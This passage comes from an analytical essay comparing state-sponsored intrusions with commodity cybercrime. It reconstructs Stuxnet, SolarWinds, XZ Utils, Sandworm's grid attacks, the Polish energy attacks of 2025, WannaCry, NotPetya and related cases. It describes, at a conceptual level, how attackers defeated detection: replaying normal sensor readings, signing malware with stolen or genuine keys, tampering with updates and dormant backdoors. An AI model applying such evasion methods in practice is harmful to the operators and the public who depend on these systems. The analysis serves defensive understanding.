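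Counting whole campaigns makes bulk attackers look more successful too. A phishing campaign that reaches ten million people will almost always catch somebody, which counts as success by the standard people usually apply to spies. But a bulk attacker will accept any victim who responds, while a spy needs to get into a particular organisation. The most useful figure for comparing the two would be the share of deliberately chosen organisations that an attacker tried to enter but never did.

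Only the attackers could supply that figure in full, and intelligence services don't publish their failures. Defenders know about some of the attempts they blocked, but they often can't tell whether a spy or a criminal was responsible, especially when both use the same old flaw. Mandiant's investigators see few blocked attempts, because a company that has repelled an attack seldom hires anyone to investigate it.

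The civil-society studies come closer because they start from the emails that arrived, whether or not anyone opened them. They show that a small organisation can receive tailored attacks for years. But receiving an attack email doesn't mean that a break-in followed. A member who forwards a suspicious message to researchers has also probably recognised it as an attack, so the messages that fooled their recipients are the least likely to be in the collection.

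## State campaigns that succeeded, from Stuxnet to SolarWinds and after

Individual successes can show how an attacker got past defences that stop most malware, though not how often state campaigns work. Investigators have reconstructed two in unusual detail. Stuxnet, malware designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, became public in 2010. In the SolarWinds campaign, which became public in December 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service entered US government departments through a tampered software update.

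### What Stuxnet was meant to do

Iran's Natanz plant enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges with fragile rotors. Iran never managed to run its IR-1 centrifuge reliably, so it built new centrifuges faster than the old ones broke. It also installed a protection system that shut off a failing centrifuge while the rest of its group, or cascade, kept running. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a control-system specialist's analysis of Stuxnet, describes two separate attacks, one of which used this protection system against the plant.

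Stuxnet's first attack closed valves so that gas entered the centrifuges but couldn't leave, and the rising pressure strained the rotors. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found that the version with this attack was in circulation by November 2007 and in development two years earlier. The second attack, which dates from 2009, sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack.

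Neither attack seems to have aimed at destroying the plant in one go. The first version monitored the centrifuges and could stop before the gas turned solid. Solid gas would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and made the cause easy to find. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) adds that this version attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module, enough to damage many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

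Slow damage also made sense because Iran had so many spares. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back two years, and that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have set it back no further. The slow version also had the advantage of making Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. This account of what Stuxnet's makers wanted is inferred from the code, and no document from the operation confirms it.

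Researchers generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. According to the journalism behind this attribution, which Aanonsen summarises in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), President Bush wanted a third option besides diplomacy and support for an Israeli air strike. Aanonsen also warns that the record depends on opaque and selectively available sources.

### What the attackers had to know

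Stuxnet's code contained details that would be useless at almost any other site. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, point out that the code lists 1,064 hertz as the normal motor frequency. An official from a government tracking Iran's programme had given them the same figure for the IR-1 centrifuge in 2008, before the second version appeared. The maximum in the code, 1,410 hertz, is very close to the speed at which an IR-1 rotor would fly apart.

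Stuxnet also checked for particular makes of frequency converter, the devices that set the motors' speed, before it attacked. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly, didn't know which converters Iran used there, so if the plant was the target, the attackers had information the inspectors lacked. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had these converters, which makes this evidence that the plant was the target weaker than the match in frequencies.

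Some of the knowledge the attackers needed was public. Langner worked out much of the plant's layout from Iranian television footage and pictures of a presidential visit in 2008, which showed the control-room screens. But the attackers also had to know how the equipment would react. Langner concludes that they must have tested the code on a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave quite differently.

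Estimates of Stuxnet's cost differ widely, partly because they cover different things. Symantec's dossier estimated that five to ten core developers might have needed six months, not counting managers and testers. That would fit the third of RAND's five levels, which well-known criminal groups can reach. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* reports a claim that development cost between $1 billion and $2 billion, which would match or exceed the budget for RAND's highest level. The source attributed the claim to former CIA director Michael Hayden, and two experienced malware researchers doubted the amount. Even if it is far too high, ten programmers could not have supplied the test cascade or the intelligence about the plant.

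### How the code reached an isolated plant

The control systems at Natanz were air-gapped, meaning they had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the code in. The attackers relied on contractors, who worked on the plant's most sensitive equipment with their own laptops and USB sticks and had much weaker security than the plant.

The 2007 version of Stuxnet could infect a computer only if someone installed it there or opened an infected project file in the software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. The 2009 version copied itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. Langner takes this as a sign that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who serviced the plant and needed code that could reach it by spreading on its own.

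Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had infected, so Symantec could trace its path. About 12,000 infections in the samples went back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected one of these organisations in June 2009, March 2010 and May 2010. The March version accounts for 69% of the traced infections, although the April version was almost identical. Symantec suggests that the March infection may have started in a department with looser security, or that the collection of samples was incomplete.

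Journalists have reported that an agent helped carry the code into the plant, but their accounts conflict. In *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) report that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence posed as a mechanic, supplied data about the plant and later brought in the malware on a USB stick. In 2024 the newspaper de Volkskrant instead named a Dutch engineer and reported that he had installed a water pump with the malware on it. According to SecurityWeek, Langner replied that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet. If there was an agent, the operation combined a state intrusion with an insider, whereas the contractors Langner describes could have carried the later version unknowingly.

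### Why the operators saw normal readings

During the pressure attack, the malware sat between the plant's sensors and its control program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the automatic alarms while the pressure rose. It also miscalibrated the pressure sensors, so the devices that should have opened the relief valves registered the dangerous pressure as normal.

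According to Langner, the malware carried out the speed attack by suspending the normal control program, which stopped updating the values in the controller's memory. Any screen that displayed those values would have kept showing the speed from before the attack. Many accounts say instead that the malware replayed recorded data during this attack too. Aanonsen, for example, writes that operators saw recordings made weeks earlier while the rotors changed speed. Langner calls this the most common technical mistake about Stuxnet, and his version is probably the better guide because it comes from the code itself.

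The speed attack was easier to notice. Anyone in the hall without ear protection should have been able to hear 164 centrifuges slow from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120. An engineer who checked the controllers closely would also have found the control program stalled for up to an hour, but apparently nobody at Natanz had a reason to look.

### How it was found, and what had failed to stop it

In 2007 somebody submitted the first version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Nobody recognised it as malware until about six years later, when researchers knew from the later versions what to look for. The self-copying version went undetected for about a year, until VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, reported it on 17 June 2010.

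That version was more conspicuous because it exploited five Windows flaws, four that Microsoft had not yet fixed (zero-days) and an older one that it had. Other malware had used one of the zero-days in November 2008, and a security magazine had published details of another in April 2009, 17 months before Microsoft fixed it. Defenders who followed up these clues could have deprived the attackers of both.

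Natanz and its suppliers had several of the usual defences available, and each failed for a different reason.

- Antivirus programs compared files with known malware, and no earlier sample of Stuxnet existed. The first version also looked like an ordinary project file for industrial software.
- Windows checks whether a driver carries a valid digital signature, which is supposed to prove who made it. The attackers signed theirs with certificates stolen from two hardware companies.
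- The air gap blocked attacks over the internet, but contractors crossed it in the course of their work.
- Security updates could not have closed the four flaws before Microsoft knew about them. At the level of the industrial controllers, the malware mostly used legitimate features, which a supplier has no reason to remove.
- The operators trusted their instruments, and the attackers knew which instruments to falsify.

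The later version was still spreading when analysts began to examine it. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The count includes only machines that could contact the attackers' servers, so it would have missed the isolated ones at Natanz. Iran had blocked those connections in August, so the attackers could no longer change the code or follow its progress, but the copies already inside the plant could keep running on their own.

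### How much it delayed Iran

The damage at Natanz is much less certain than the break-in. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. Officials close to the IAEA put normal breakage at up to 10% a year, or about 870 centrifuges in a plant of that size. Losing 1,000 within a few months would be several times the usual rate.

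The timing fits an attack. In one module of 18 cascades, 12 were enriching uranium in June 2009, the month of the first infections that Symantec traced. The number fell to ten in August and six in November, and by early 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. A batch of badly made centrifuges could have caused the same decline, though Albright and colleagues find it hard to explain why such a batch would have run well at first. Iran's president admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. Langner cautions that the 2009 faults could have had a different cause, since no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

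Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) calls the evidence that Stuxnet caused damage circumstantial and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. Her main evidence is IAEA data, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, show that the Natanz plant's performance improved every year, including during the supposed attack. She thinks Iran may even have gained on balance, because it became more careful about security while the rest of the world believed its programme was in trouble.

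Albright and colleagues had noticed the same rise in output, but answered that production remained far below what the centrifuges were designed for, so Iran may have made less enriched uranium than it had planned. In an update reported in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), they called the effect significant but accepted that Iran had kept adding to its stockpile. The dispute is therefore over how fast output would have grown without Stuxnet, and Barzashka concedes that it might have grown faster. The IAEA's figures can't settle this because they record only what Iran produced. Barzashka estimates no delay, Langner estimates two years, and the security company Kaspersky has claimed five or more.

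The intrusion matters more than the delay it caused when comparing this attack with bulk attacks. The attackers got into a plant with no internet connection and stayed hidden for years, which none of these writers disputes.

### SolarWinds from first access to discovery

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, makes Orion, a program administrators use to monitor their networks. Orion needs wide access to those networks, often including the passwords to other systems. The Russian attackers broke into SolarWinds and altered Orion before the company sent it to customers. SolarWinds and FireEye, the security company that uncovered the campaign, published most of the dates of the attack.

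| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2019 | First access, in SolarWinds' original timeline |
| 12 September to 4 November 2019 | The attackers insert harmless test code into Orion |
| 20 February 2020 | They prepare and insert the real backdoor |
| 26 March 2020 | Customers start to receive tampered updates |
| 4 June 2020 | The attackers remove their tools from the systems that build Orion |
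| 8 December 2020 | FireEye announces that intruders have stolen some of its own tools |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye reveals the backdoor in Orion |

SolarWinds later moved its date for the attackers' first access back to January 2019. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, gives the same date in its 2022 review. Investigators never established for certain how the attackers got in. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged, in a lawsuit it later dropped, that the attackers had logged in to the company's remote-access system with stolen credentials.

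The attackers spent almost two months on a test run, altering a product that thousands of organisations use and taking nothing from any of them, to find out whether anyone would notice. They added the backdoor only after that. A criminal group could have done the same, but it would have had to pay its staff for more than a year before earning anything from the victims.

SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed a tampered version. The attackers went further into only a small fraction of these networks. In February 2021 the White House put the number of victims at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The intrusions affected the departments of the Treasury, Commerce, State, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice. The Justice Department said the intruders might have had access to about 3% of its Office 365 mailboxes.

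FireEye found the campaign after someone registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account. When the security team asked, the employee said the phone wasn't theirs. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the earliest trace of the intruders was on the company's Orion server. His staff then took the software apart and found the backdoor. Because FireEye specialises in investigating break-ins, it was perhaps the victim most likely to pursue such a clue, but the attackers had already stolen tools from it.

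### Warnings that led nowhere

Others had come close to discovering the compromise months earlier. According to Kim Zetter's reconstruction in *Wired*, the Justice Department noticed in late May 2020 that a server running a trial version of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar address. It brought in Mandiant, then part of FireEye, and asked SolarWinds for help, but the company's engineers found no flaw in the software and the inquiry petered out.

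In July, the security company Volexity was removing intruders from an American think tank's network and suspected that they had entered through its Orion server. Volexity couldn't work out how, so it had nothing definite to report to SolarWinds. That autumn, another security company, Palo Alto Networks, blocked suspicious activity on its own Orion server. It contacted SolarWinds, but nobody found the backdoor.

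Each of these organisations saw one odd server. Combining the three observations, as a mail provider combines spam reports, would have made Orion the obvious common factor, but nobody did so. The reports were months apart and reached different people, and the one company that heard from several victims had already looked at its software and found nothing wrong.

### Why a trusted update got past several defences

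The attackers inserted their code before SolarWinds signed the finished update, so the company unknowingly put its genuine digital signature on the malware. Customers who checked the signature, as they should, found it valid. Stuxnet's makers had needed to steal certificates to sign their malware.

One compromised supplier thus defeated several layers of defence at once, the case that Lohn's layered-defence formula handles badly. Firewalls let Orion communicate because it was an approved program. Some antivirus programs never scanned it because SolarWinds had advised customers to exempt Orion's folders from scans that might interfere with it. Customers who patched promptly, normally good practice, received the backdoor sooner. EINSTEIN, the US government's system for detecting intrusions at federal agencies, mainly checked for known threats and had no earlier sample of the backdoor to compare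 against.

The attackers also worked to avoid detection. FireEye reported that the backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks and disguised its messages as Orion's routine traffic. It also checked for security tools that might expose it and stayed inactive if it found any. Microsoft found that the tools for the next stage differed on every machine, down to the file names and the servers they contacted. Finding the tools on one machine would therefore have given a defender almost no help in finding them on another.

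In June 2021 CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking the Orion server's outgoing internet connections would have neutralised the backdoor. The agency had seen victims with such a firewall who suffered no further intrusion, though it said this measure isn't practical for every organisation. Blocking these connections had been standard advice for years, and it protected some customers from one of the most sophisticated campaigns on record before anyone had discovered the backdoor.

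### Spreading widely to reach a few

Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers to reach one plant, and the SolarWinds attackers sent their backdoor to about 18,000 organisations to enter about a hundred. Both campaigns had specific targets but spread with as little effort as a bulk attack, because Stuxnet copied itself and SolarWinds delivered the backdoor to its own customers.

The criminals Herley describes have to guess in advance which victims are worth the work, whereas the attackers behind Stuxnet and SolarWinds infected machines first and selected their targets afterwards. Stuxnet compared each machine with a description of its target and did damage only if they matched. The SolarWinds backdoor sent back enough information for people to decide which networks to investigate further. An attacker who doesn't know which contractor will visit the plant, or which supplier a ministry trusts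 with its passwords, can find out the same way.

Every extra copy of a piece of malware is another chance for someone to discover it. Stuxnet's first version, which couldn't spread by itself, stayed unrecognised for about six years after it reached VirusTotal, compared with about a year for the version that could. Two versions are too few to measure the effect, and the second was also more conspicuous in other ways. The SolarWinds attackers limited the risk by leaving their backdoor dormant in most networks. They were discovered in one of the few networks they entered, after someone there noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

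Each tampered update reached thousands of organisations that the attackers didn't care about, and any of them could have warned the real targets. This helps defenders only if one of those organisations examines what an approved program is doing and reports what it finds.

### Later campaigns

In four more recent cases, the attackers got in by a variety of routes. Western governments attribute the first three to China. F5, the victim in the fourth, has blamed a state without naming it.

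| Campaign | Known duration | Means of discovery | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023 | At least six weeks | An alert that the State Department had written for its own mailbox logs | Forged logins made with a Microsoft signing key |
| Volt Typhoon, public since 2023 | At least five years in some networks | Searches by Microsoft and US agencies | Flaws in internet-facing devices, including some zero-days |
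| Salt Typhoon, public since 2024 | More than three years in one network | Searches by CISA in federal networks, then tips from companies | Stolen passwords and old flaws in network devices |
| F5, public since 2025 | At least a year, according to press reports | F5 noticed in August 2025 and hasn't said how | Not public |

In the Exchange Online case, the intruders read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. The intruders used a key from 2016 that Microsoft should have retired years before. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open those of government departments. Microsoft never found out how the intruders had obtained the key.

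The State Department caught the intruders because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own rule to detect unusual mailbox access. Microsoft, which ran the service, learned of the intrusion from the State Department. Victims without those logs had no comparable way to detect it.

The group Volt Typhoon has entered American power, water, transport and communications networks, and US agencies believe it is preparing to disrupt them in a future conflict. Once inside, it mostly uses the administration tools already there, so antivirus programs have little malware to find. Another group, Salt Typhoon, has spied through telephone companies in the United States and elsewhere. In 2025, agencies from more than a dozen countries reported that it had been very successful at exploiting publicly known flaws and that they had not seen it use any zero-days. Cisco's researchers found that it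 usually got into Cisco devices with stolen passwords, and in one case through a flaw the company had fixed in 2018.

F5 makes equipment that controls traffic to the websites and programs of many large organisations. Attackers stole some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed, which could help them look for ways into its customers' systems later. The company said it knew of no undisclosed critical flaw and had found no sign that anyone had tampered with its updates.

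### State resources and ordinary failures

Only a few parts of these campaigns clearly needed a state. Stuxnet's makers needed secret knowledge of a nuclear plant and a way to test their code on uranium centrifuges. The SolarWinds attackers needed staff who could work for over a year without income and then prepare separate tools for each victim. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators that his engineers thought at least 1,000 people had worked on the attack. That number would put the attack at RAND's highest level, but it was an outside estimate from a company that was also a victim, and a breach is easier to excuse when the attacker is huge.

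Langner estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could skip that work. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few suppliers, so knowledge gained at one site applies to many others. He therefore expected that groups without a state's resources could carry out cruder attacks of the same type.

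Ordinary failures account for a large share of the rest. Microsoft kept an old key in use, telephone companies left known flaws unfixed, and many organisations let a monitoring server contact any address on the internet. CISA also found that in some intrusions, the SolarWinds attackers got in through a guessed or badly protected password rather than through Orion. A successful intrusion into a government department is therefore weak evidence that it required exceptional skill.

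Fixing these failures might not have kept the attackers out for good. The think tank that Volexity was helping in July 2020 had already removed the same group twice. The first time, the intruders had been inside for several years. They came back through a flaw in the organisation's mail server, and after Volexity removed them again, they returned through Orion.

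## Failed state campaigns and attackers that mix the two kinds

The intruders who kept returning to Volexity's client behaved as one would expect if patient attackers were in a separate arms race. Other cases fit less well. Some patient operations failed, one of them partly because of ordinary security software, and some governments have released malware that spread as indiscriminately as criminal malware.

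### A half-second delay

XZ Utils is a free compression program that most Linux systems include. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that affected remote logins to Linux servers. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and become one of its maintainers. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name. Many observers suspect a state because the attack took such patience, but one determined programmer might have done the same, so the case isn't strong evidence about what governments do.

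Freund, a database developer with no background in security research, found the backdoor in xz. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a tool for finding memory errors had reported problems. The tampered releases dated from late February and 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). When Freund published his findings on 29 March, few Linux distributions had adopted those releases, and most of those that had were using them only in pre-release versions.

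Automated tools had therefore raised an alarm, but the attacker was responsible for responding to it. Someone using the maintainer's account discussed "fixes" for the errors on mailing lists and released a second version meant to stop them. Freund thought someone might have hijacked the account, but considered this less likely because of those messages. The attacker clearly had the project's signing key, as Liguori (2024) pointed out in *Re* the same day, so a valid signature proved as little as it had for SolarWinds.

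Luck played a large part, because a more efficient backdoor would have given Freund less reason to look. Preparation also helped, because distributions test new software on volunteers' machines before releasing it to everyone, and Freund was using one of these early versions.

Software could do some of what Freund did. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged releases but not in the public source code, and a program can compare the two. But packages often differ from their source for harmless reasons, and most slow logins are harmless too, so such checks would mostly raise false alarms because of the base-rate problem. A simpler check worked in 2021, when a user of the software-testing company Codecov noticed that a script failed its checksum, a test of whether anyone has altered a file. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* compares that user's warning to Freund's. Any customer could have automated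 the checksum test, but Freund had to investigate an odd symptom without knowing there was anything to find.

### Ukraine's grid in April 2022

Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence (the GRU), caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In April 2022 it tried again with Industroyer2, an updated version of the malware from the 2016 attack. *Industroyer2* (2022), an analysis by ESET, a security company that helped with the response, found that the attackers had scheduled the malware to cut power early on a Friday evening. They also planned to use other programs to destroy data on the computers that operators would have needed to restore power.

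AP's *Ukraine says potent Russian hack against power grid thwarted* reports an official estimate that 2 million people would have lost electricity if the attack had succeeded. The hackers disrupted part of the control system at one station, but Ukraine says its defenders prevented any outage. Victor Zhora, a senior cybersecurity official, told reporters "we were very lucky" and declined to explain how the defenders stopped the attack. An earlier government notice had said that the hackers briefly switched off nine stations. According to CyberScoop, Zhora called that notice preliminary and stood by his account, so the claim that there was no outage depends on the statements of a government at war.

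The public record suggests that shared intelligence mattered. Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers tried (and failed) to disrupt Ukraine's power grid* (2022) reports that Ukraine's emergency response team worked with ESET and Microsoft, and that the intruders had broken in no later than February. Defenders thus had at least five weeks to notice them. ESET had also seen one of the data-destroying programs at a Ukrainian bank on 14 March, 25 days before the attack on the grid. Sandworm reused a tool and so gave defenders a sample, as bulk attackers do all the time. Industroyer2 gave defenders fewer clues, because the attackers have to rebuild it for each victim and had used its predecessor only once, about five years earlier.

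Sandworm succeeded six months later, in October 2022. It opened the circuit breakers at a Ukrainian substation after two to three months with access to the system, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia improves methods of attacking Ukraine's energy sector by carrying out cyberattacks* (2023). This time it used tools already on the system instead of its own malware. Mandiant believes this made the attack faster to carry out and harder to detect, The Record reports. The victims in April and October may have been different companies, but the group kept attacking the same grid after a public failure and changed its method. A gang that wanted money would probably have looked for an easier industry.

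### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. Both the defences and the results varied from site to site.

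The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders had entered its network by the spring, and its endpoint detection software flagged a probable password theft months before the attack. In July, intruders still copied the database of all user accounts. CERT Polska found signs that they were the same people as in December but couldn't confirm it.

In December the attackers used administrator rights to run a wiper, malware that destroys data, on the plant's computers. Antivirus software didn't recognise the file, but the endpoint software kept decoy files on the machines and stopped any program that began to alter them. It halted the wiper on more than 100 computers where the wiper was already running. According to ESET's *DynoWiper update*, the attackers changed the wiper slightly and tried twice more that day, probably without success. All three versions destroyed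 files in much the same way, so in Lohn's terms they were closer to identical attempts than to independent ones. ESET is describing its own product, but CERT Polska also reports that the software blocked the wiper. The attackers also overwrote parts of the disks on at least one server by another method.

ESET rarely sees Sandworm use a wiper that security products already detect, and it lists 19 families of destructive malware the group has deployed. A defence that recognises known files will usually miss such an attacker's next tool. The decoy files worked because even a new wiper has to alter files. A spy who only read them would not have triggered an alert.

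The farms had much weaker protection. Their remote-access devices required only a password, and much of the equipment still had its factory password. The attackers damaged the controllers, and grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or 5% of national output. The main protection against a blackout was the grid's spare capacity rather than any security product. At some farms, someone had changed the factory password on the operators' computer. The attackers tried to break the new one, failed and left that computer undamaged.

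The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, partly succeeded. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers reached the plant from a wind farm through the grid operator's private mobile network. They explored the plant's systems for a week and then shut down a steam turbine. Staff restored the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and customers did not lose heating.

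The plant's managers blamed a contractor's engineers and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks that day. Tracing the attackers' route then took more than three months of work, because they had wrecked the device they came through and destroyed other records. In the SolarWinds case, by contrast, nobody had put the separate warnings together. Software could compare such reports automatically, but only if companies report failures they can't explain.

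Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in it overlapped with those of a group that MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* links to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. ESET attributes the wiper to Sandworm with medium confidence. Both could be right, since in 2025 ESET saw another group break into targets in Ukraine and pass them to Sandworm. CERT Polska calls the manufacturing company an opportunistic target with no link to the others, and the company's firewall settings had already appeared on a criminal forum.

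### Ransomware crews that buy their way in

Ransomware gangs often combine a bulk attack with a targeted one. One group gets in through malicious advertisements and passes the access to a second group, which works through the network by hand. The median hand-off now takes 22 seconds instead of hours because, Kutscher explains, the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original infection. Attackers got in through an earlier break-in by someone else in 30% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 15% the year before.

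Twenty-two seconds is too short to study a company, so any careful choice of victim must come after the hand-off, when the second group can see what it has been given. That group then looks for and destroys whatever would let the victim recover without paying, such as backups. This later work resembles a state intrusion more than a spam campaign.

Under this arrangement, defenders no longer have a working day in which a person can deal with the first infection, and only an automatic response is fast enough. But a filter that blocks the malicious advertisement also prevents the manual attack that would have followed, so progress against bulk attacks still helps. The crew also still has to make a profit, and if one network resists, it can move on to another that someone has already broken into.

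### States that steal, and states that spread worms

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves had compromised the supplier of Bybit's wallet software and changed what the software displayed. Bybit's staff then approved the transfer, believing it was routine. The thieves wanted money, but a theft that large can pay for almost any amount of preparation, so the need to make a profit gave Bybit little protection.

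WannaCry, which the United States and Britain also attribute to North Korea, by contrast spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers around the world in May 2017, locking their files and demanding payment. McNeil (2018), in *When Obscurity Is Not a Defense*, calls it a purely destructive attack disguised as ransomware, while others regard it as a clumsy attempt to make money.

Ordinary defences against bulk attacks worked on WannaCry wherever people used them. Microsoft had fixed the flaw two months earlier, so the worm couldn't use it to enter an updated computer, but many owners hadn't installed the fix. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024) recounts that the same thing had happened with the Conficker worm in 2008, when nearly a third of the affected systems remained exposed. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher behind MalwareTech, then registered a web address that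 WannaCry contacted before spreading, which turned out to switch the worm off. This worked despite the worm's state backing because every copy had the same weakness.

NotPetya followed a month later. Sandworm spread it through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it destroyed data at companies far beyond Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. AP puts the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to enter others, so installing Microsoft's fix wasn't enough to stop it. Sandworm didn't need to do any work specific to Maersk, because Maersk used the accounting program.

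Espionage can spread just as widely. McNeil describes a 2017 attack through the computer-cleaning program CCleaner, in which a suspected state attacker infected about 2.27 million systems to spy on 12 technology companies. That is roughly 190,000 infected systems per intended victim, whereas the SolarWinds attackers infected about 180 organisations for each one they went on to enter.

Tools also pass between the two kinds of attacker. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread with the help of an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Criminals later used it to install ransomware and cryptocurrency miners. State groups also use tools that criminals use. The attackers at the large Polish plant used several freely available hacking tools, and the plant's endpoint software detected traces of at least one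 of them. A detector that vendors improve by watching criminals can therefore catch a state group that uses the same tools.

### Which differences predict the outcome

The table places these cases on the four dimensions that the labels "criminal" and "state" usually combine.

| Case | Motive | Choice of target | Resources | Patience | Automated defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Years | Raised errors that the attacker explained away |
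| Industroyer2 | Sabotage | Chosen substations | Large | Weeks or months | Role not public |
| Large Polish plant | Sabotage | One chosen plant | Large | Probably nine months | Missed the file but stopped most of the damage |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Sabotage | Many sites with similar weaknesses | Large | Weeks | Little in place |
| Ransomware crew | Money | Networks that others have opened | Large | Low | Can stop the first stage |
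| Bybit | Money for a state | One exchange | Large | Weeks | Failed |
| WannaCry | Disputed | Any computer with the flaw | A state group with a leaked tool | Low | Held on updated computers |
| NotPetya | Sabotage | Ukraine, then anyone connected | Large | Months | Often failed, even on updated computers |

An attacker's motive is a poor predictor of whether a defence will hold. If WannaCry was meant to make money, it had the same motive and government behind it as the Bybit theft, but a free update protected people only from WannaCry. Motive matters more at the end of an attack, when saboteurs and extortionists, unlike spies, have to do something visible.

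An attacker's resources don't predict much about how far an attack gets either. A well-equipped group failed to get into a wind farm's computer because someone had changed a password, while the XZ backdoor may have been the work of one person. Patience is a better predictor. The XZ attacker gained authority over the project through patience, and the intruders in Poland gained administrator rights the same way. But decoy files stopped the wiper despite nine months of access, and the Bybit theft took only weeks.

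What attackers do after a failure depends largely on whether they insist on a particular target. Sandworm came back to Ukraine's grid, but a ransomware crew has no reason to return to a network where it failed while easier ones are available.

The human effort that goes into getting past a particular defence explains the results better than any of the four. WannaCry and NotPetya both took almost no work per victim, but NotPetya did much better against updated computers because Sandworm had taken over an update that its victims trusted. Sandworm did that work once and used it against thousands of victims. In Herley's formula for the cost of an attack, *F* + *cN*, this effort belongs to the fixed cost *F*, not the cost per victim *c*. An attack can therefore be scalable in his sense and still be expensive, original and hard to filter. This explanation rests on only a handful of famous incidents.

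### Two races or one continuum

In the continuum view, spam and espionage are opposite ends of a single scale, and defences fail gradually as attackers put more skilled work into beating them. RAND's five levels form such a scale. In Lohn's formula, too, an attacker's chance of getting in rises smoothly with the number of independent attempts, with no threshold separating criminals from spies.

Whether state-sponsored intrusions and commodity cybercrime are separate arms races depends on when attackers give up. A gang with a hundred other networks to choose from should give up early, while an intelligence service that needs one ministry's files may try hundreds of times. If most attackers stop either very early or very late, there are in practice two races, even though the same formula covers both. Ransomware crews weaken the case for this division because a large enough ransom justifies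 many attempts on one company. The Bybit theft weakens it further, since the thieves had as much reason to persist as a spy would.

A continuum between state and criminal attackers describes methods of entry better than two separate races do. State groups use factory passwords, public tools and leaked firewall settings, and criminals use some tools that states once kept secret, so a good defence against one group stops some attacks by the other. The idea of two races is more convincing for what happens after a successful defence. Criminals often give up on a victim who stops them, but Ukraine's successful defence in April 2022 didn't protect its grid in October. Nobody can tell whether there is a real gap between the two groups without the number of failed attempts, which breach statistics also lack.

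The readings also lead to different expectations if new attempts come to take much less effort to prepare. If effort is all that separates the two kinds of attacker, criminals will start to get through defences that now stop them, and the past record of filters will be a poor guide to how well they stop even criminals. If willingness to accept a different victim matters more, criminals will still tend to move on when they meet resistance, and the main danger will come from attackers who will accept no other target.

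## AI systems as attackers in trials and incidents

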